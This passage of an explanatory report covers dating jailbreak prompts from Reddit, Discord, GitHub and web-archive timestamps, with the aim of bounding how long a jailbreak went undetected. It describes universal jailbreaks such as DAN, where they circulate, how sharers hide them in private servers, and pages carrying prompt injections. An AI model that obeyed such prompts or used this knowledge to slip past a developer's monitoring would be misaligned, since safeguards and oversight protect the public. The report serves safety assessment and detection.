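# Dating jailbreaks from public posts on Reddit, Discord and GitHub

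## What a public post can show about a jailbreak's first use

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers requests in ordinary language. Its developer trains it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or malicious software, and may add filters that screen questions and answers. A jailbreak prompt is text written to make the model answer requests that these safeguards would normally block. One of the oldest and best known, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, tells ChatGPT to play a character who doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) named their paper *Do Anything Now* after it and gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets.

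Many jailbreaks are reusable. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious message into an exploit, the wording that gets past the safeguards, and a payload, the forbidden request. In a universal jailbreak, the exploit stays the same and the user swaps in whatever payload they want. This makes the jailbreak worth sharing with strangers. It may also make it possible to date, because people leave recognisable copies of the same text wherever they paste it.

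### Why people post jailbreaks

Much of the posting began as a hobby. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, about their attempts to make language models misbehave. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about the harm these systems could do, and one wanted to show people that the protections quickly fail against a clever opponent. Others mentioned the attention a good post brings, or hoped to be hired to do this work. The researchers approached the most active participants in online discussions, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who kept their methods private.

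Many more people try to jailbreak chatbots than post about it. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in the summer of 2024. Over a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and about half of those had tried more than once. Their reasons split almost evenly between entertainment, testing the limits and looking for specific information. The figures include failed attempts, and most of these people probably never wrote anything reusable. Still, a great many people could discover a working jailbreak, and only some of them will share it publicly.

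Those who do post can be quick. Inie and colleagues report that public demonstrations of failures appeared within hours of each new model release by a big company. The demonstrations were scattered across social media, many of them as screenshots, and a few prolific posters kept collections that the developers consulted.

### Why the undetected period matters

When a developer discovers a jailbreak, it needs to know when the jailbreak was first used so that it can decide how far back to search its records for harmful answers. Outside assessors, such as regulators and government testing institutes, can also use this date, because the length of time a jailbreak went undetected is a measure of how well the developer's monitoring works.

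Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how much this can matter. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a threshold. Theirs concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. They simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and defeats the safeguards completely. Risk rose quickly, and with their example settings it crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak emerged. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, which appears to leave a two-month margin.

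But the three months run from the jailbreak's appearance, while the promised month runs from when the developer identifies the rising risk. On that reading, the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. If it circulates unseen for longer, the promised month will end after the three months are over. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and the model a toy, and say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone do serious damage in a few days. With other settings, the result would still depend on how quickly the developer notices the jailbreak.

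### Five dates and two bounds

Five dates matter in what follows.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R | Release date | The day the model or safeguard that the jailbreak defeats went into service |
| U | First use | The first time anyone used the jailbreak successfully on the model in question |
| P | First public post | The earliest time the jailbreak appeared where outsiders could read it |
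| A | First archived copy | The earliest dated copy that a given archive or dataset holds |
| D | Detection date | The day the developer became aware of the jailbreak |

The exploitation period, D − U, is the time from first use to detection, which is what the developer and the assessor want to know. The posting lag, P − U, is the time from first use to first public post.

In the simplest case, a model is released (R), someone uses a jailbreak that works (U), someone posts it (P), and an archive saves a copy (A). Detection can happen at any point from the first successful use onward. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that learns of jailbreaks from its own classifiers, from reports on the internet and from a bounty program that pays people to report flaws. Only the internet reports require an earlier public post. Real developers also learn of jailbreaks privately. Most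 of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) came from experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, through the bug bounty of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and through the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

U is the date least likely to be on record, but the other dates confine it. Suppose that somebody posted a working jailbreak before the developer noticed it. First use then came no later than the post, so U ≤ P, and the time from first use to detection is at least as long as the time from the post to detection. Nor could anybody have used the jailbreak on the model before the model was in service, so R ≤ U, and the exploitation period cannot exceed the time from release to detection. Together:

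D − P ≤ D − U ≤ D − R

The date of a public post gives the minimum time a jailbreak was in use before the developer detected it, and the model's release date gives the maximum. In an invented example, a model is released on 1 March, a working jailbreak appears on Reddit on 20 March, and the developer learns of it on 30 April. The jailbreak was then in use for at least 41 days before detection and at most 60.

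The two bounds differ by P − R, here 19 days, which does not depend on D. The uncertainty about the exploitation period therefore equals the gap between release and post, even if the developer knows exactly when it noticed the jailbreak. That gap is negligible for a jailbreak posted within hours of a release, but it can be a year for one that surfaces much later.

In practice an investigator seldom knows P. What survives is a copy in some archive, and the archive may have missed the original post or saved it late. Since P ≤ A, the archived copy gives a weaker minimum:

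D − A ≤ D − P ≤ D − U

If the earliest surviving copy in the example is dated 2 April, the minimum falls from 41 days to 28, which is still true but less informative. If the earliest copy dates from after 30 April, the archive gives no minimum, even though the post went up in March.

Some datasets, by design, widen the gap between a jailbreak's first use and its recorded date. Piet and colleagues reconstructed the history of JailbreakChat, a website where users rated jailbreaks, from 188 saved copies spread unevenly over ten months of 2023. They dated each prompt to the day its votes peaked and discarded the earlier data. This is sensible for studying how jailbreaks spread, but it gives any prompt that took time to become popular a date later than its first post.

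For example, the earliest copy of DAN that Shen and colleagues found is from 8 January 2023, in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. ChatGPT had been public since 30 November 2022. If DAN was first used on that initial version of ChatGPT, its first use could fall anywhere in a span of 39 days.

### When the minimum holds

A post on its own proves only that the jailbreak's text existed, but everything above assumed that it also worked. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They tested the prompts, in 71 altered forms such as translations and encodings, against nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of the attempts produced harmful content. The models refused outright in 52.9% of attempts and gave ambiguous or partial answers in most of the rest.

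That figure counts attempts, so it isn't the share of posted jailbreaks that work. A prompt that succeeded in its original wording against a single model would barely affect it, and a developer may have blocked some of the prompts between the post and the test. Even so, the figure shows that a poster's claim isn't enough to establish that a jailbreak worked. Shen and colleagues had a similar worry about their collection, because nearly four in five of the accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once, which suggested that the posters were amateurs.

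Different kinds of evidence that a jailbreak worked can give different dates for its first use. The best evidence is a post that shows the model's forbidden answer, because somebody must have obtained that answer before posting it. Screenshots are easy to fake, so a second person's result is worth having. Where the post contains only the prompt, a reader's comment may confirm that it worked. Shen and colleagues found that comments under such posts often discuss whether the prompt works, and JailbreakChat let users vote prompts up when they worked and down when they failed. But a confirming comment shows only that first use came before the comment, not necessarily before the post. If the Reddit post of 20 March had shown no output and the first confirmation had come on 24 March, the safe minimum would be 37 days instead of 41.

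Testing the posted text later gives even weaker evidence. An investigator can sometimes run the text on a model snapshot, a fixed and dated version that stays available after newer versions appear. Success there shows that the jailbreak could have worked when it was posted. It doesn't show that anyone had already used it successfully, though that is usually a fair inference because most people who share a jailbreak have tried it. Failure on a current model shows very little, because developers may have blocked the method since the post. The people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed saw developers block methods from one week to the next.

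The success must also be against the model being studied. Suppose the developer in the example replaces its model on 1 April with a better protected one, which the March jailbreak also defeats. For the new model, R is 1 April, so the maximum exploitation period is 29 days. The post of 20 March sets no minimum for the new model, because nobody could have used the jailbreak on it before it was in service. A minimum would need evidence of success from after 1 April. The maximum depends on the release date being right, so if outside testers had the model before the public did, R has to be the day their access began.

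A post from after the detection date sets no minimum above zero for the exploitation period, because the detection date minus the post date (D − P) is negative and a period can't be shorter than zero. This will be common for jailbreaks that reach the developer through a bounty and become public only once a fix is in place. Such a jailbreak may have been in use for months before detection or not at all, and the post is not enough to tell which.

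### Why use evidence from outside the developer

The developer's own logs are the obvious place to look for a jailbreak's first use, but outsiders cannot search them. Piet and colleagues wanted to test jailbreak detectors on model providers' real traffic, but privacy restrictions ruled that out, so they turned to public sources. Even an assessor with special access depends on what the developer has kept and chooses to hand over, and the developer has some interest in the period of use appearing short.

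The date of a public post doesn't depend on whether the developer was looking at the time, because the platform or the archive recorded it, and anyone who doubts it can check the copy. The other end of the interval, D, usually has to come from the developer, in a report or a dated announcement, and an error in D shifts both bounds by the same number of days. Even without D, a post can show that a developer's stated date for a jailbreak's first use is wrong, if the post is from before that date and shows the jailbreak working on the same model.

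Public posts have two main weaknesses as evidence. People may use a jailbreak for some time before anyone posts it, in which case the minimum understates the true exploitation period by the length of that delay. Some jailbreaks are never posted publicly at all. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to spread their prompts to public platforms, to avoid detection, and Inie and colleagues mention an invitation-only Slack workspace for professional red-teamers. If a jailbreak stays inside such a group, outsiders have no P and can calculate only the maximum, D − R.

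## What the timestamps on Reddit, Discord, GitHub and archived pages record

The date of a public jailbreak comes from a timestamp, which may record when somebody posted the text, when they last edited it, or when a crawler (a program that copies web pages) saved it. These events can be months apart. Anyone using a timestamp as P or A has to find out which event it records and whether the text now on the page was already there at that time.

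Dating a jailbreak too early does more harm than dating it too late, which only weakens the minimum exploitation period. A date that is too early makes the minimum wrong, because it counts time before anyone had posted the jailbreak, so the developer appears to have missed it.

### Reddit's creation and edit times

Reddit's servers record a creation time for every post and comment, which neither the author nor a moderator can change. *JSON*, a reference page in Reddit's public code repository, lists it as `created_utc`, a count of seconds in universal time. The website shows readers their own local time, so a screenshot taken in California one evening can show a date one day earlier than the recorded one. That difference can matter for a jailbreak that appeared within hours of a model's release.

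Authors can edit the body of a post or comment, so the text may be newer than the creation time. Reddit records edits in a second field, `edited`, which is "false" if the body hasn't been edited. According to *JSON*, this field gives the time of the edit, except on some old comments, where it is only "true". The field stores only one time, so a later edit overwrites the time of an earlier one, and Reddit publishes no edit history.

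An edited post keeps its original creation time, so text added later can be dated too early. If someone lists three jailbreaks in a January post and adds a fourth in May, an investigator could easily date the fourth to January. This is most likely with long-running lists and pinned guides. The safe date for the text of an edited post is the time of the edit, unless other evidence, such as a reply quoting the prompt, shows that the text was there earlier. A jailbreak's distinctive name in a Reddit title is also evidence, because Reddit doesn't let users change titles, but the name alone doesn't establish what the prompt said. If a post only links to a prompt on another site, the creation time dates the link, not the prompt.

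Deleting a Reddit post usually removes its text but leaves an entry with its creation time. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of academic research on the site, explains that Reddit's API, which programs use to request its data, marks the missing text as "deleted" if the author took it down and "removed" if a moderator did. How Reddit handled this in its early years is unclear. The review also warns that when people close their accounts, their names change to "[deleted]", which applied to around a quarter of the comments in one large collection. The text of those comments may well survive.

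A Reddit post's ID number, which is part of its web address, provides a rough check on its date. Newer posts get higher numbers, with occasional gaps, according to CAT4SMR's *Data Capture Field Notes*, a guide for researchers who collect social media data. If someone circulated a copy of a post with a false creation time, the creation times of the posts numbered just before and after it would reveal the change.

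### Copies in Pushshift and Arctic Shift

Reddit's API is a poor tool for finding a jailbreak's first post. *PETLP* (2025) reports a June 2023 test in which a program requested posts from 18 current-affairs forums through the API and got few that were more than about six months old. *PETLP* suggests that the API has a rolling six-month window, but the cause could also be Reddit's limit of about a thousand items per listing, which busy forums fill quickly. An investigator who already knows a post's ID can request its current state, but finding an unknown first post requires a searchable copy of the whole site.

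For most of Reddit's history, that copy came from Pushshift, an independent project. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes its files of posts and comments from June 2005 to April 2019. Each record includes Reddit's creation and edit times and `retrieved_on`, the time Pushshift's crawler fetched the copy.

With all three, an investigator can usually work out how far back the text goes. In the earlier invented example, the post went up on 20 March and detection came on 30 April. Suppose the live post also shows an edit on 12 May. If Pushshift fetched the post on 21 March, with the jailbreak in it and the edit field still "false", the text dates from 20 March and the minimum exploitation period is 41 days. If the copy shows an edit on the morning of 21 March, the text can be safely dated only to 21 March and the minimum is 40 days. If there is no copy, the investigator can place the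 text no earlier than 12 May, which is after detection, so the post gives no minimum.

How soon Pushshift made its copies therefore matters. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021), which drew on 733 million posts and 6.2 billion comments, notes that Pushshift collected material soon after people wrote it and so may have missed later changes. This mostly helps with dating, because an early copy preserves the original wording, but anything that users or Reddit deleted before Pushshift copied it is missing.

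Reddit users sometimes delete a post before an archive copies it. In *reddit deletions 3*, Reagle compared Pushshift's copies of a sample of 2018 posts with the same posts on Reddit. Pushshift copied each post within 19 hours, but by the time it did, users had already deleted the text of 15% of them. When Reagle checked Reddit later, the share had risen to 52%, so Pushshift had saved roughly seven in ten of the posts that users eventually deleted. The sample seems to come from advice forums, where people have personal reasons to take a post down, so the rates for jailbreak posts could be quite different.

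Moderators tend to take days to act. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) found that they removed comments most often in the first three days after posting. A check after a week found 93% of the removals seen in a second check more than two months after posting. A crawler that arrives within hours should therefore copy many posts before human moderators remove them, though probably not before the automatic filters that act almost at once.

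Pushshift also left some things out systematically. According to *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), its data exclude quarantined communities, which Reddit places behind a warning, and may lack posts that Reddit flagged as spam. Even so, the collection for January 2023, the month of the earliest copy of DAN in Shen and colleagues' data, holds 36 million posts and 254 million comments. Random gaps seem to be a smaller problem. *The anatomy of Reddit* cites an estimate that 0.65% of posts and 0.043% of comments from 2006 to early 2016 were missing. This may be too high because it is based on gaps in the numbering that could have technical causes. If an archive lacks a jailbreak's first post, a spam filter is a more plausible reason than a random gap.

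Reddit cut off Pushshift's access to its API in 2023. Pushshift had kept posts that users deleted and had been slow to act on erasure requests, and Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* gives this as one of the purported reasons for the cutoff. Arctic Shift has since taken over much of Pushshift's role. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, describe it as a maintained successor and used it to sample posts and comments up to November 2025. GitPedia's *Arctic shift* lists a later release, dated 11 June 2026, that covers May 2026.

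Arctic Shift offers its data through a web page, an API and bulk files. Its text search covers only one forum or one user at a time, according to Archivarix's *arctic shift*, so searching all of Reddit for a prompt means downloading the files. These are large, since Reddit users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025 alone, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, which ailewu posted for Reddit's policy team. Arctic Shift also accepts requests to remove data, according to Heitmann's *arctic shift*. Investigators therefore have good reason to keep the original file, because a record they have relied on may later disappear from the archive.

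Datasets that researchers have already cleaned are less suitable for finding a jailbreak's first post. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) started with 849,603 posts from 20 forums about AI and excluded about 181,000 removed or deleted posts, over a fifth of the total. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) also excluded such posts from the main ChatGPT forum, along with posts that had fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. These filters make sense for studying opinion, but they can exclude a jailbreak's first post, because it may have drawn no replies or moderators may have removed it within a day.

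### Discord message numbers

Discord is a chat service divided into separate communities called servers. Many jailbreak discussions take place there, and Shen and colleagues drew on six servers. Discord assigns every message a 64-bit ID that contains the time the message arrived.

The first 42 bits count the milliseconds since the start of 2015. The other 22 identify the machine that issued the number and distinguish messages from the same millisecond. To recover the time, one divides the number by 2²² (4,194,304), discards the remainder, and adds the resulting milliseconds to midnight on 1 January 2015:

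time = start of 2015 + ⌊message number ÷ 2²²⌋ milliseconds

Every Discord message has an ID that includes the time it was created. Discord's developer documentation uses 175928847299117063 as an example ID. Dividing it by 4,194,304 (2^22) and dropping the remainder gives 41,944,705,796, the number of milliseconds since the start of 2015, which corresponds to 30 April 2016 at 11:18:25 UTC. The sender cannot choose or change a message's ID.

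Editing works much as it does on Reddit. The message keeps its number, and a separate field holds the time of the latest edit. Members see an "edited" label but not the earlier wording. If someone posted a harmless line in March and replaced it with a jailbreak in June, the message number would still give the March date. The edit time is therefore the safe date to use for an edited message.

Deleted messages are harder to recover on Discord than on Reddit, because nobody has archived Discord as completely as Pushshift archived Reddit. Once an author or moderator deletes a Discord message, its text survives only if a member happened to save it. But a link to a Discord message includes the message number, which gives the time of the message. If somebody pasted the link on Reddit, an investigator can still date the deleted message, but would need another source for its text.

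Members can export a Discord channel's history to a file, but anyone can edit that file or invent a message ID that decodes to a convenient date. The ID is good evidence if Discord still returns the message when a member requests it. It is fairly good evidence if two members who don't know each other hold matching exports, while a screenshot is much weaker evidence.

Many servers also require an invitation. A message on one of these servers can serve as P if the invitation link is openly available, since outsiders can then join and read it, but not if an administrator admits members one by one. If a server changes from closed to open, new members may be able to read old messages whose numbers date from long before outsiders had access.

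Even messages on a closed server can help date first use. Suppose a member of a private server posted a jailbreak on 10 March, with a convincing example of it working against the new model, and the jailbreak reached Reddit on 20 March and was detected on 30 April. The first public post is still 20 March, but somebody had used the jailbreak by 10 March, so the minimum exploitation period rises from 41 days to 51. Outsiders can't count on having this evidence, because a member must share the messages.

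### GitHub: commit dates and push events

GitHub stores projects, mostly software, in collections of files called repositories, and people also use it to keep lists of jailbreaks. It runs on Git, a program that records successive versions of the files. Each saved version, called a commit, has two dates, both of which can be false.

A Git commit's author date is supposed to show when someone wrote the change, and its committer date when someone entered it into this version of the project's history. They differ if, for example, a maintainer reorders older commits, which normally keeps the author date but updates the committer date. Git takes both dates from the user's computer clock by default, but the user can set either to any date, so someone can easily make a commit today and date it to last January.

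A commit date can also be misleading for innocent reasons. The computer's clock may be wrong, or someone may have kept the files on their own machine for months before uploading them. An investigator can use the commit date as a lead, but it isn't enough on its own to support a claim that a jailbreak was public on that day.

The time of a push, the act of sending commits to GitHub, is better evidence than the commit date. GitHub records each push to a public repository as an event, using its own clock, and publishes a feed of recent events. The feed doesn't go back far, but GH Archive, an independent project, has saved it in hourly files since 2011. A user who backdates a commit doesn't control either record.

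A push event doesn't contain the files. It does contain the commit's hash, a long string that Git computes from the content of every file in that version, the commit's dates and the hashes of the commits before it. Changing a single word anywhere in that chain produces a different hash. This lets an investigator connect the event to the text:

1. Find the commit in which the jailbreak first appears in the repository.
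2. Look in GH Archive for the earliest push event whose hash belongs to that commit or to a later one built on it.
3. Recompute the hash from the surviving files. If it matches, the jailbreak was on GitHub by the time of that event.

In an invented case, a commit containing a jailbreak is dated 5 January but first reached GitHub in a push on 2 June. The defensible date is 2 June. The author may have had the text in January, but no evidence from outside their own computer supports that.

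Pushes to a private GitHub repository don't appear in the public event feed. When the owner makes the repository public, a different event marks the change, and the whole commit history becomes visible with its original dates. That event dates the first public appearance, which can be much later than the commits. Copied repositories can also mislead anyone who relies on commit dates, because a copy includes the project's history. A repository created last week can contain commits from years ago.

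If the owner deletes a repository, its events remain in GH Archive but its files may not. Other users' copies can supply the missing files, as can Software Heritage, a nonprofit source code archive that records the date of each visit to a repository. An owner can also overwrite a repository's history without deleting the repository, but comparing the hashes in successive push events will often reveal the change. Comments and discussion threads on GitHub are easier to date because GitHub's servers set their creation times.

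### Bracketing a date with web captures

The owner of an ordinary website can put any date on a page, so the useful dates come from third-party archives. The best known is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of pages and records the time of each copy from its own clock. Anyone can ask it to save a page, but they can't choose the date it records.

A single capture proves only that the text was on the page by then. An earlier capture without the text narrows things down from the other side. If L is the time of the last capture without the jailbreak, F the time of the first capture with it, and T the moment when it appeared on the page, then:

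L < T ≤ F

In the running example, suppose that an archived capture of a website's list of prompts lacks the jailbreak on 3 March and the next capture, on 24 March, includes it. The owner added it at some point between those dates. An investigator should use the later date to calculate the minimum exploitation period, so A is 24 March and the minimum is 37 days. Because the 3 March capture lacks the jailbreak, this page published it at most 58 days before the end of the period. Someone could already have posted it elsewhere, so the capture does not show that the jailbreak was unknown on 3 March.

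Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, applied this kind of check to thousands of web pages containing prompt injections, which are instructions meant for an AI model that reads the page, often hidden from human visitors. They found 9,676 such pages in an October 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, another web archive. They then looked in the Internet Archive for copies from about 3, 6 and 12 months earlier, accepting captures up to a week from each target date.

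| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already held an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

A page that was clean 12 months earlier and held an injection 6 months earlier must have gained it in between, which dates the injection to within about half a year. For the 65.8% of pages that already held one 12 months earlier, the captures give only a latest possible date, and an investigator would have to look at older ones. Khodayari and colleagues didn't need to, since they were measuring how long injections last. They also searched the old and new copies for the same list of nearly 4,000 typical phrases, so an older copy could count even if it held a different injection. To date a particular jailbreak, an investigator has to check that the text in the captures matches.

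The sample also leaves out injections that site owners had removed by October 2025, which makes injections look more durable than they are. When Khodayari and colleagues visited live pages in January 2026, 1,583 of 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements were gone. About a third had apparently disappeared in three months, although some sites may have shown the automated browser a different page. An archive is most useful for these pages, since the live site can no longer show when the text was up.

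If a page has many captures, an investigator can search them by halves to find when a text first appeared, as long as the text stayed up once added. They check the middle capture for the text, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. With 200 captures, this takes about eight steps. If the owner removed the text and later restored it, the search can find a later appearance instead of the first, so it helps to check several earlier captures too.

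A capture that doesn't show a jailbreak can also be misleading. Some pages load their text from a database after opening, or show it only after a click or a login, so the crawler may have saved the page without the prompts. When someone opens an old capture, the Wayback Machine may fill in missing parts from captures made at other times. An investigator should check that the capture contains comparable text, such as other prompts on the same list, and that the relevant part of the page has the same date as the rest.

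### How access has narrowed since 2023

Reddit was once unusually easy to archive. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) recounts that in April 2023 Reddit announced new limits on its API to stop companies from using its data to train AI models. From July, free users could make at most 100 requests a minute if they had registered their program and ten if they had not. Reddit also planned to restrict API access to mature content, which could include jailbreaks for sexual material. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, the changes set off a protest in June 2023. Moderators closed many forums, some permanently, and others marked their forums' entire contents as removed. A search for posts from that summer may therefore be incomplete.

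According to Archive Team, Reddit users have been able to hide the list of their past posts since June 2025, though the posts themselves stay public. This makes it harder to trace a jailbreak through the post history of someone known to have shared it.

In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Wayback Machine from saving posts, comments and user profiles, leaving only the home page. Reddit said AI companies had been taking its data from the archive, according to a Verge report quoted in Willison (2025), *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*. Researchers can therefore no longer use Wayback captures to narrow down when a Reddit post written since then was edited.

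Four months later Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with over 229,000 members. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported the ban on 18 December 2025. The notice on the forum's page cited Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of Reddit, and gave no further detail. Arctic Shift's older files should still contain copies made before the ban, but visitors to Reddit can no longer check them against the forum.

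It is less certain where the members went. PiunikaWeb says that many turned up on Discord and that some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gives no figures for either. The website-checking service urlert reports a forum with the banned community's name on Lemmy, software that lets anyone run a Reddit-like site, but nothing shows how many of the original members use it. PiunikaWeb also says that GitHub was taking down jailbreak repositories, without giving examples. If much of the activity did move to Discord, it left Reddit, the best archived of these platforms, for one of the worst archived.

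X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms of service to forbid jailbreaking its AI systems from 15 January 2026, PiunikaWeb reports. Reddit data remained available in 2026. Arctic Shift was still publishing new files in June, and Dai and colleagues were running a website that tracked the ChatGPT forum daily. But an investigator who wants an independent copy of a recent Reddit post now depends heavily on a single volunteer project.

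### Ranking the timestamps

The table ranks timestamps from hardest to easiest to falsify, based on how many independent parties someone would have to deceive to make a jailbreak look older than it is.

| Rank | Timestamp | Who sets it | What it establishes | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GitHub push event in an outside archive, with a matching commit hash | GitHub; the archive keeps its own copy | The text was on GitHub by this time | The text may have been public elsewhere earlier |
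| 2 | Web capture by the Internet Archive or Common Crawl | The archive | The text was on the page by this time | The displayed page may combine parts from different dates |
| 3 | Retrieval time in Pushshift or Arctic Shift | The archive | The text was on Reddit by this time | Someone may have altered a copy of the file before passing it on |
| 4 | Creation time of an unedited Reddit post or Discord message, or edit time of an edited one, read from the live platform | The platform | The present text was there by this time | Discord members may have seen it before outsiders could |
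| 5 | Creation time of an edited Reddit post or Discord message | The platform | Something was there at this time | The author may have added the jailbreak later |
| 6 | Time or message number in one person's export | The platform, but the holder can change the file | The holder has a record with this date | The holder may have invented the record |
| 7 | Git author or committer date | The user's computer, or the user | The user's computer or the user supplied this date | The user may have chosen an earlier date |
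| 8 | Date in a screenshot or printed on a web page | Whoever made the image or runs the site | Someone displayed this date | Anyone can change it in seconds |

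## How the 2023 "Do Anything Now" study collected its prompts

A post's timestamp can date a jailbreak only if someone collected the post. For 2023, the first full year of public jailbreaking, researchers often rely on JailbreakHub, a dataset assembled by Shen and colleagues. It holds 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, and 1,405 of them are jailbreaks. It dates each jailbreak by the earliest copy that the collectors' rules allowed, and most of those rules make the date later than the first public post. Dating a jailbreak too late is safer than dating it too early, but the error can be weeks or months.

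### Two versions of one study

Shen and colleagues released the study on 7 August 2023. On 15 May 2024, they replaced it with a much larger version, which kept the title and became a paper at the ACM CCS security conference.

| | First version (August 2023) | Revised version (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts date from | 27 December 2022 to 7 May 2023 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| Prompts | 6,387 | 15,140 |
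| Jailbreak prompts | 666 | 1,405 |
| Samples for testing models | 46,800 | 107,250 |
| Reported movement of jailbreaks | From public platforms to private ones such as Discord | From Reddit and Discord to prompt-sharing websites |

Other papers cite both versions of the study. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023), a review from the same month as the first version, cites that version's 666 jailbreaks. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) cites the study as a 2024 work but credits it with 46,800 items, the first version's number. Because the citation year can mislead, the number of jailbreaks is a better guide to which collection an author means. The distinction matters for dating because the first collection stopped in early May 2023 and can't contain anything newer.

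The "six months" of data in the first version cover only 131 days. The first and last months each have less than a week of data, and Shen and colleagues left both out of their monthly analysis. They also seem to have swapped the durations of two groups of similar jailbreaks. The group that ran from 3 to 27 April 2023 (24 days) is listed as lasting 56 days, and the group that ran from 16 February to 13 April (56 days) is listed as lasting 24.

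### Reddit: three forums and two tags

The researchers ranked Reddit's communities by how many of their posts contained the word "ChatGPT" and looked through the top 20. They chose the three whose members used tags, which Reddit calls flairs, to separate prompts, and jailbreaks in particular, from ordinary discussion. At the time of the paper's first version, r/ChatGPT had 2.3 million members, r/ChatGPTPromptGenius had 97,500 and r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500.

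The researchers used Pushshift to download the posts in three Reddit forums, going back to each forum's creation. In the two larger forums, they treated a post as a possible jailbreak if it was tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". In r/ChatGPTJailbreak, they considered every post. Members of all three tended to share prompts in a standard layout, such as a table, so a program could use the layout to extract the text. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each extracted prompt.

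In the paper's revised version, these rules reduced 163,549 posts from r/ChatGPT to 176 prompts, about one for every 930 posts. All 176 count as jailbreaks because the researchers collected only jailbreak prompts from that forum.

The tag requirement probably causes the most error in early dates. The first r/ChatGPT jailbreak in the dataset is from February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT came out, although the download went back to the forum's first day. Somebody had probably posted one there sooner, given how quickly Inie and colleagues saw demonstrations spread after a release, but the forum didn't yet have the tag or its members weren't using it consistently. If somebody later reposted an untagged jailbreak with a tag, the dataset has only the later date, even though Pushshift may hold the original post. The dataset's earliest copy of DAN, from 8 January, comes from the much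 smaller r/ChatGPTPromptGenius.

The layout requirement excludes other early posts. A member who pasted a jailbreak into the middle of a personal story, or posted it as a screenshot, would probably not have used the standard table. The researchers also collected posts but not comments, so a jailbreak that first appeared in a reply entered the dataset only if someone later posted it separately.

### Discord: six servers out of twenty

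Discord has no public list of all its servers, so Shen and colleagues used Disboard, a website where server owners advertise. They searched it for "ChatGPT", took the 20 results with the most members and found that six had channels set aside for collecting prompts. They kept posts from those channels that had tags such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass", then extracted and reviewed the prompts much as they had on Reddit.

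This method leaves out servers that don't advertise, servers too small to reach the top 20 and servers devoted to another company's model. It also leaves out general conversation on the six servers it includes. People may well test a jailbreak in an ordinary chat channel and post an edited version to the prompt channel once it works, in which case the dataset holds only the edited version.

The study sampled only six Discord servers, but they supplied 469 of its 1,405 jailbreaks, a third of the total. In a later collection, Gasmi and colleagues first saw 42.9% of their jailbreaks on Discord, which also suggests that many jailbreaks appear there first. There is therefore a fair chance that a server outside the six had an earlier copy of any given prompt.

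### Websites, datasets and the absence of GitHub

The researchers used a different rule to identify jailbreaks on each of the three websites. On AIPRM, a browser extension with a library of ready-made prompts, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the word "jailbreak" appeared in its title, description or text. On FlowGPT, where users share and label prompts, they relied on the "jailbreak" tag. They accepted every prompt on JailbreakChat, since the site existed only to collect jailbreaks.

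The rule for AIPRM misses a DAN prompt uploaded under its nickname without the word "jailbreak", and it includes innocent prompts that mention jailbreaks. Only 25 of the 3,930 AIPRM prompts in the revised version qualified. AIPRM lists a creation time for each prompt, but an outside capture would be better evidence of its date.

The last two of the 14 sources are existing datasets. AwesomeChatGPTPrompts contains prompts that ordinary users wrote to give ChatGPT a role, such as translator or storyteller. OCR-Prompts contains 50 prompts that its creators extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit with text-recognition software. Shen and colleagues checked both datasets by hand and found two jailbreaks in the first and none in the second. Neither dataset records when people posted the prompts, so they add nothing to the timeline. OCR-Prompts was also the only source of text from screenshots,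 which is how many of the earliest demonstrations circulated.

The researchers didn't search GitHub as a platform, so you can't tell from JailbreakHub whether a jailbreak was in someone's repository before it reached Reddit. Gasmi and colleagues did collect from GitHub in 2025, and the prompts they found there succeeded in 1.3% of tests, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 2.8% for Discord. On that evidence, GitHub is the worst of the three places to look for working jailbreaks. Investigators still have good reason to search it, because a single early copy is enough to give a jailbreak an earlier date, and archived push events are unusually hard to fake.

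### When each source begins and ends

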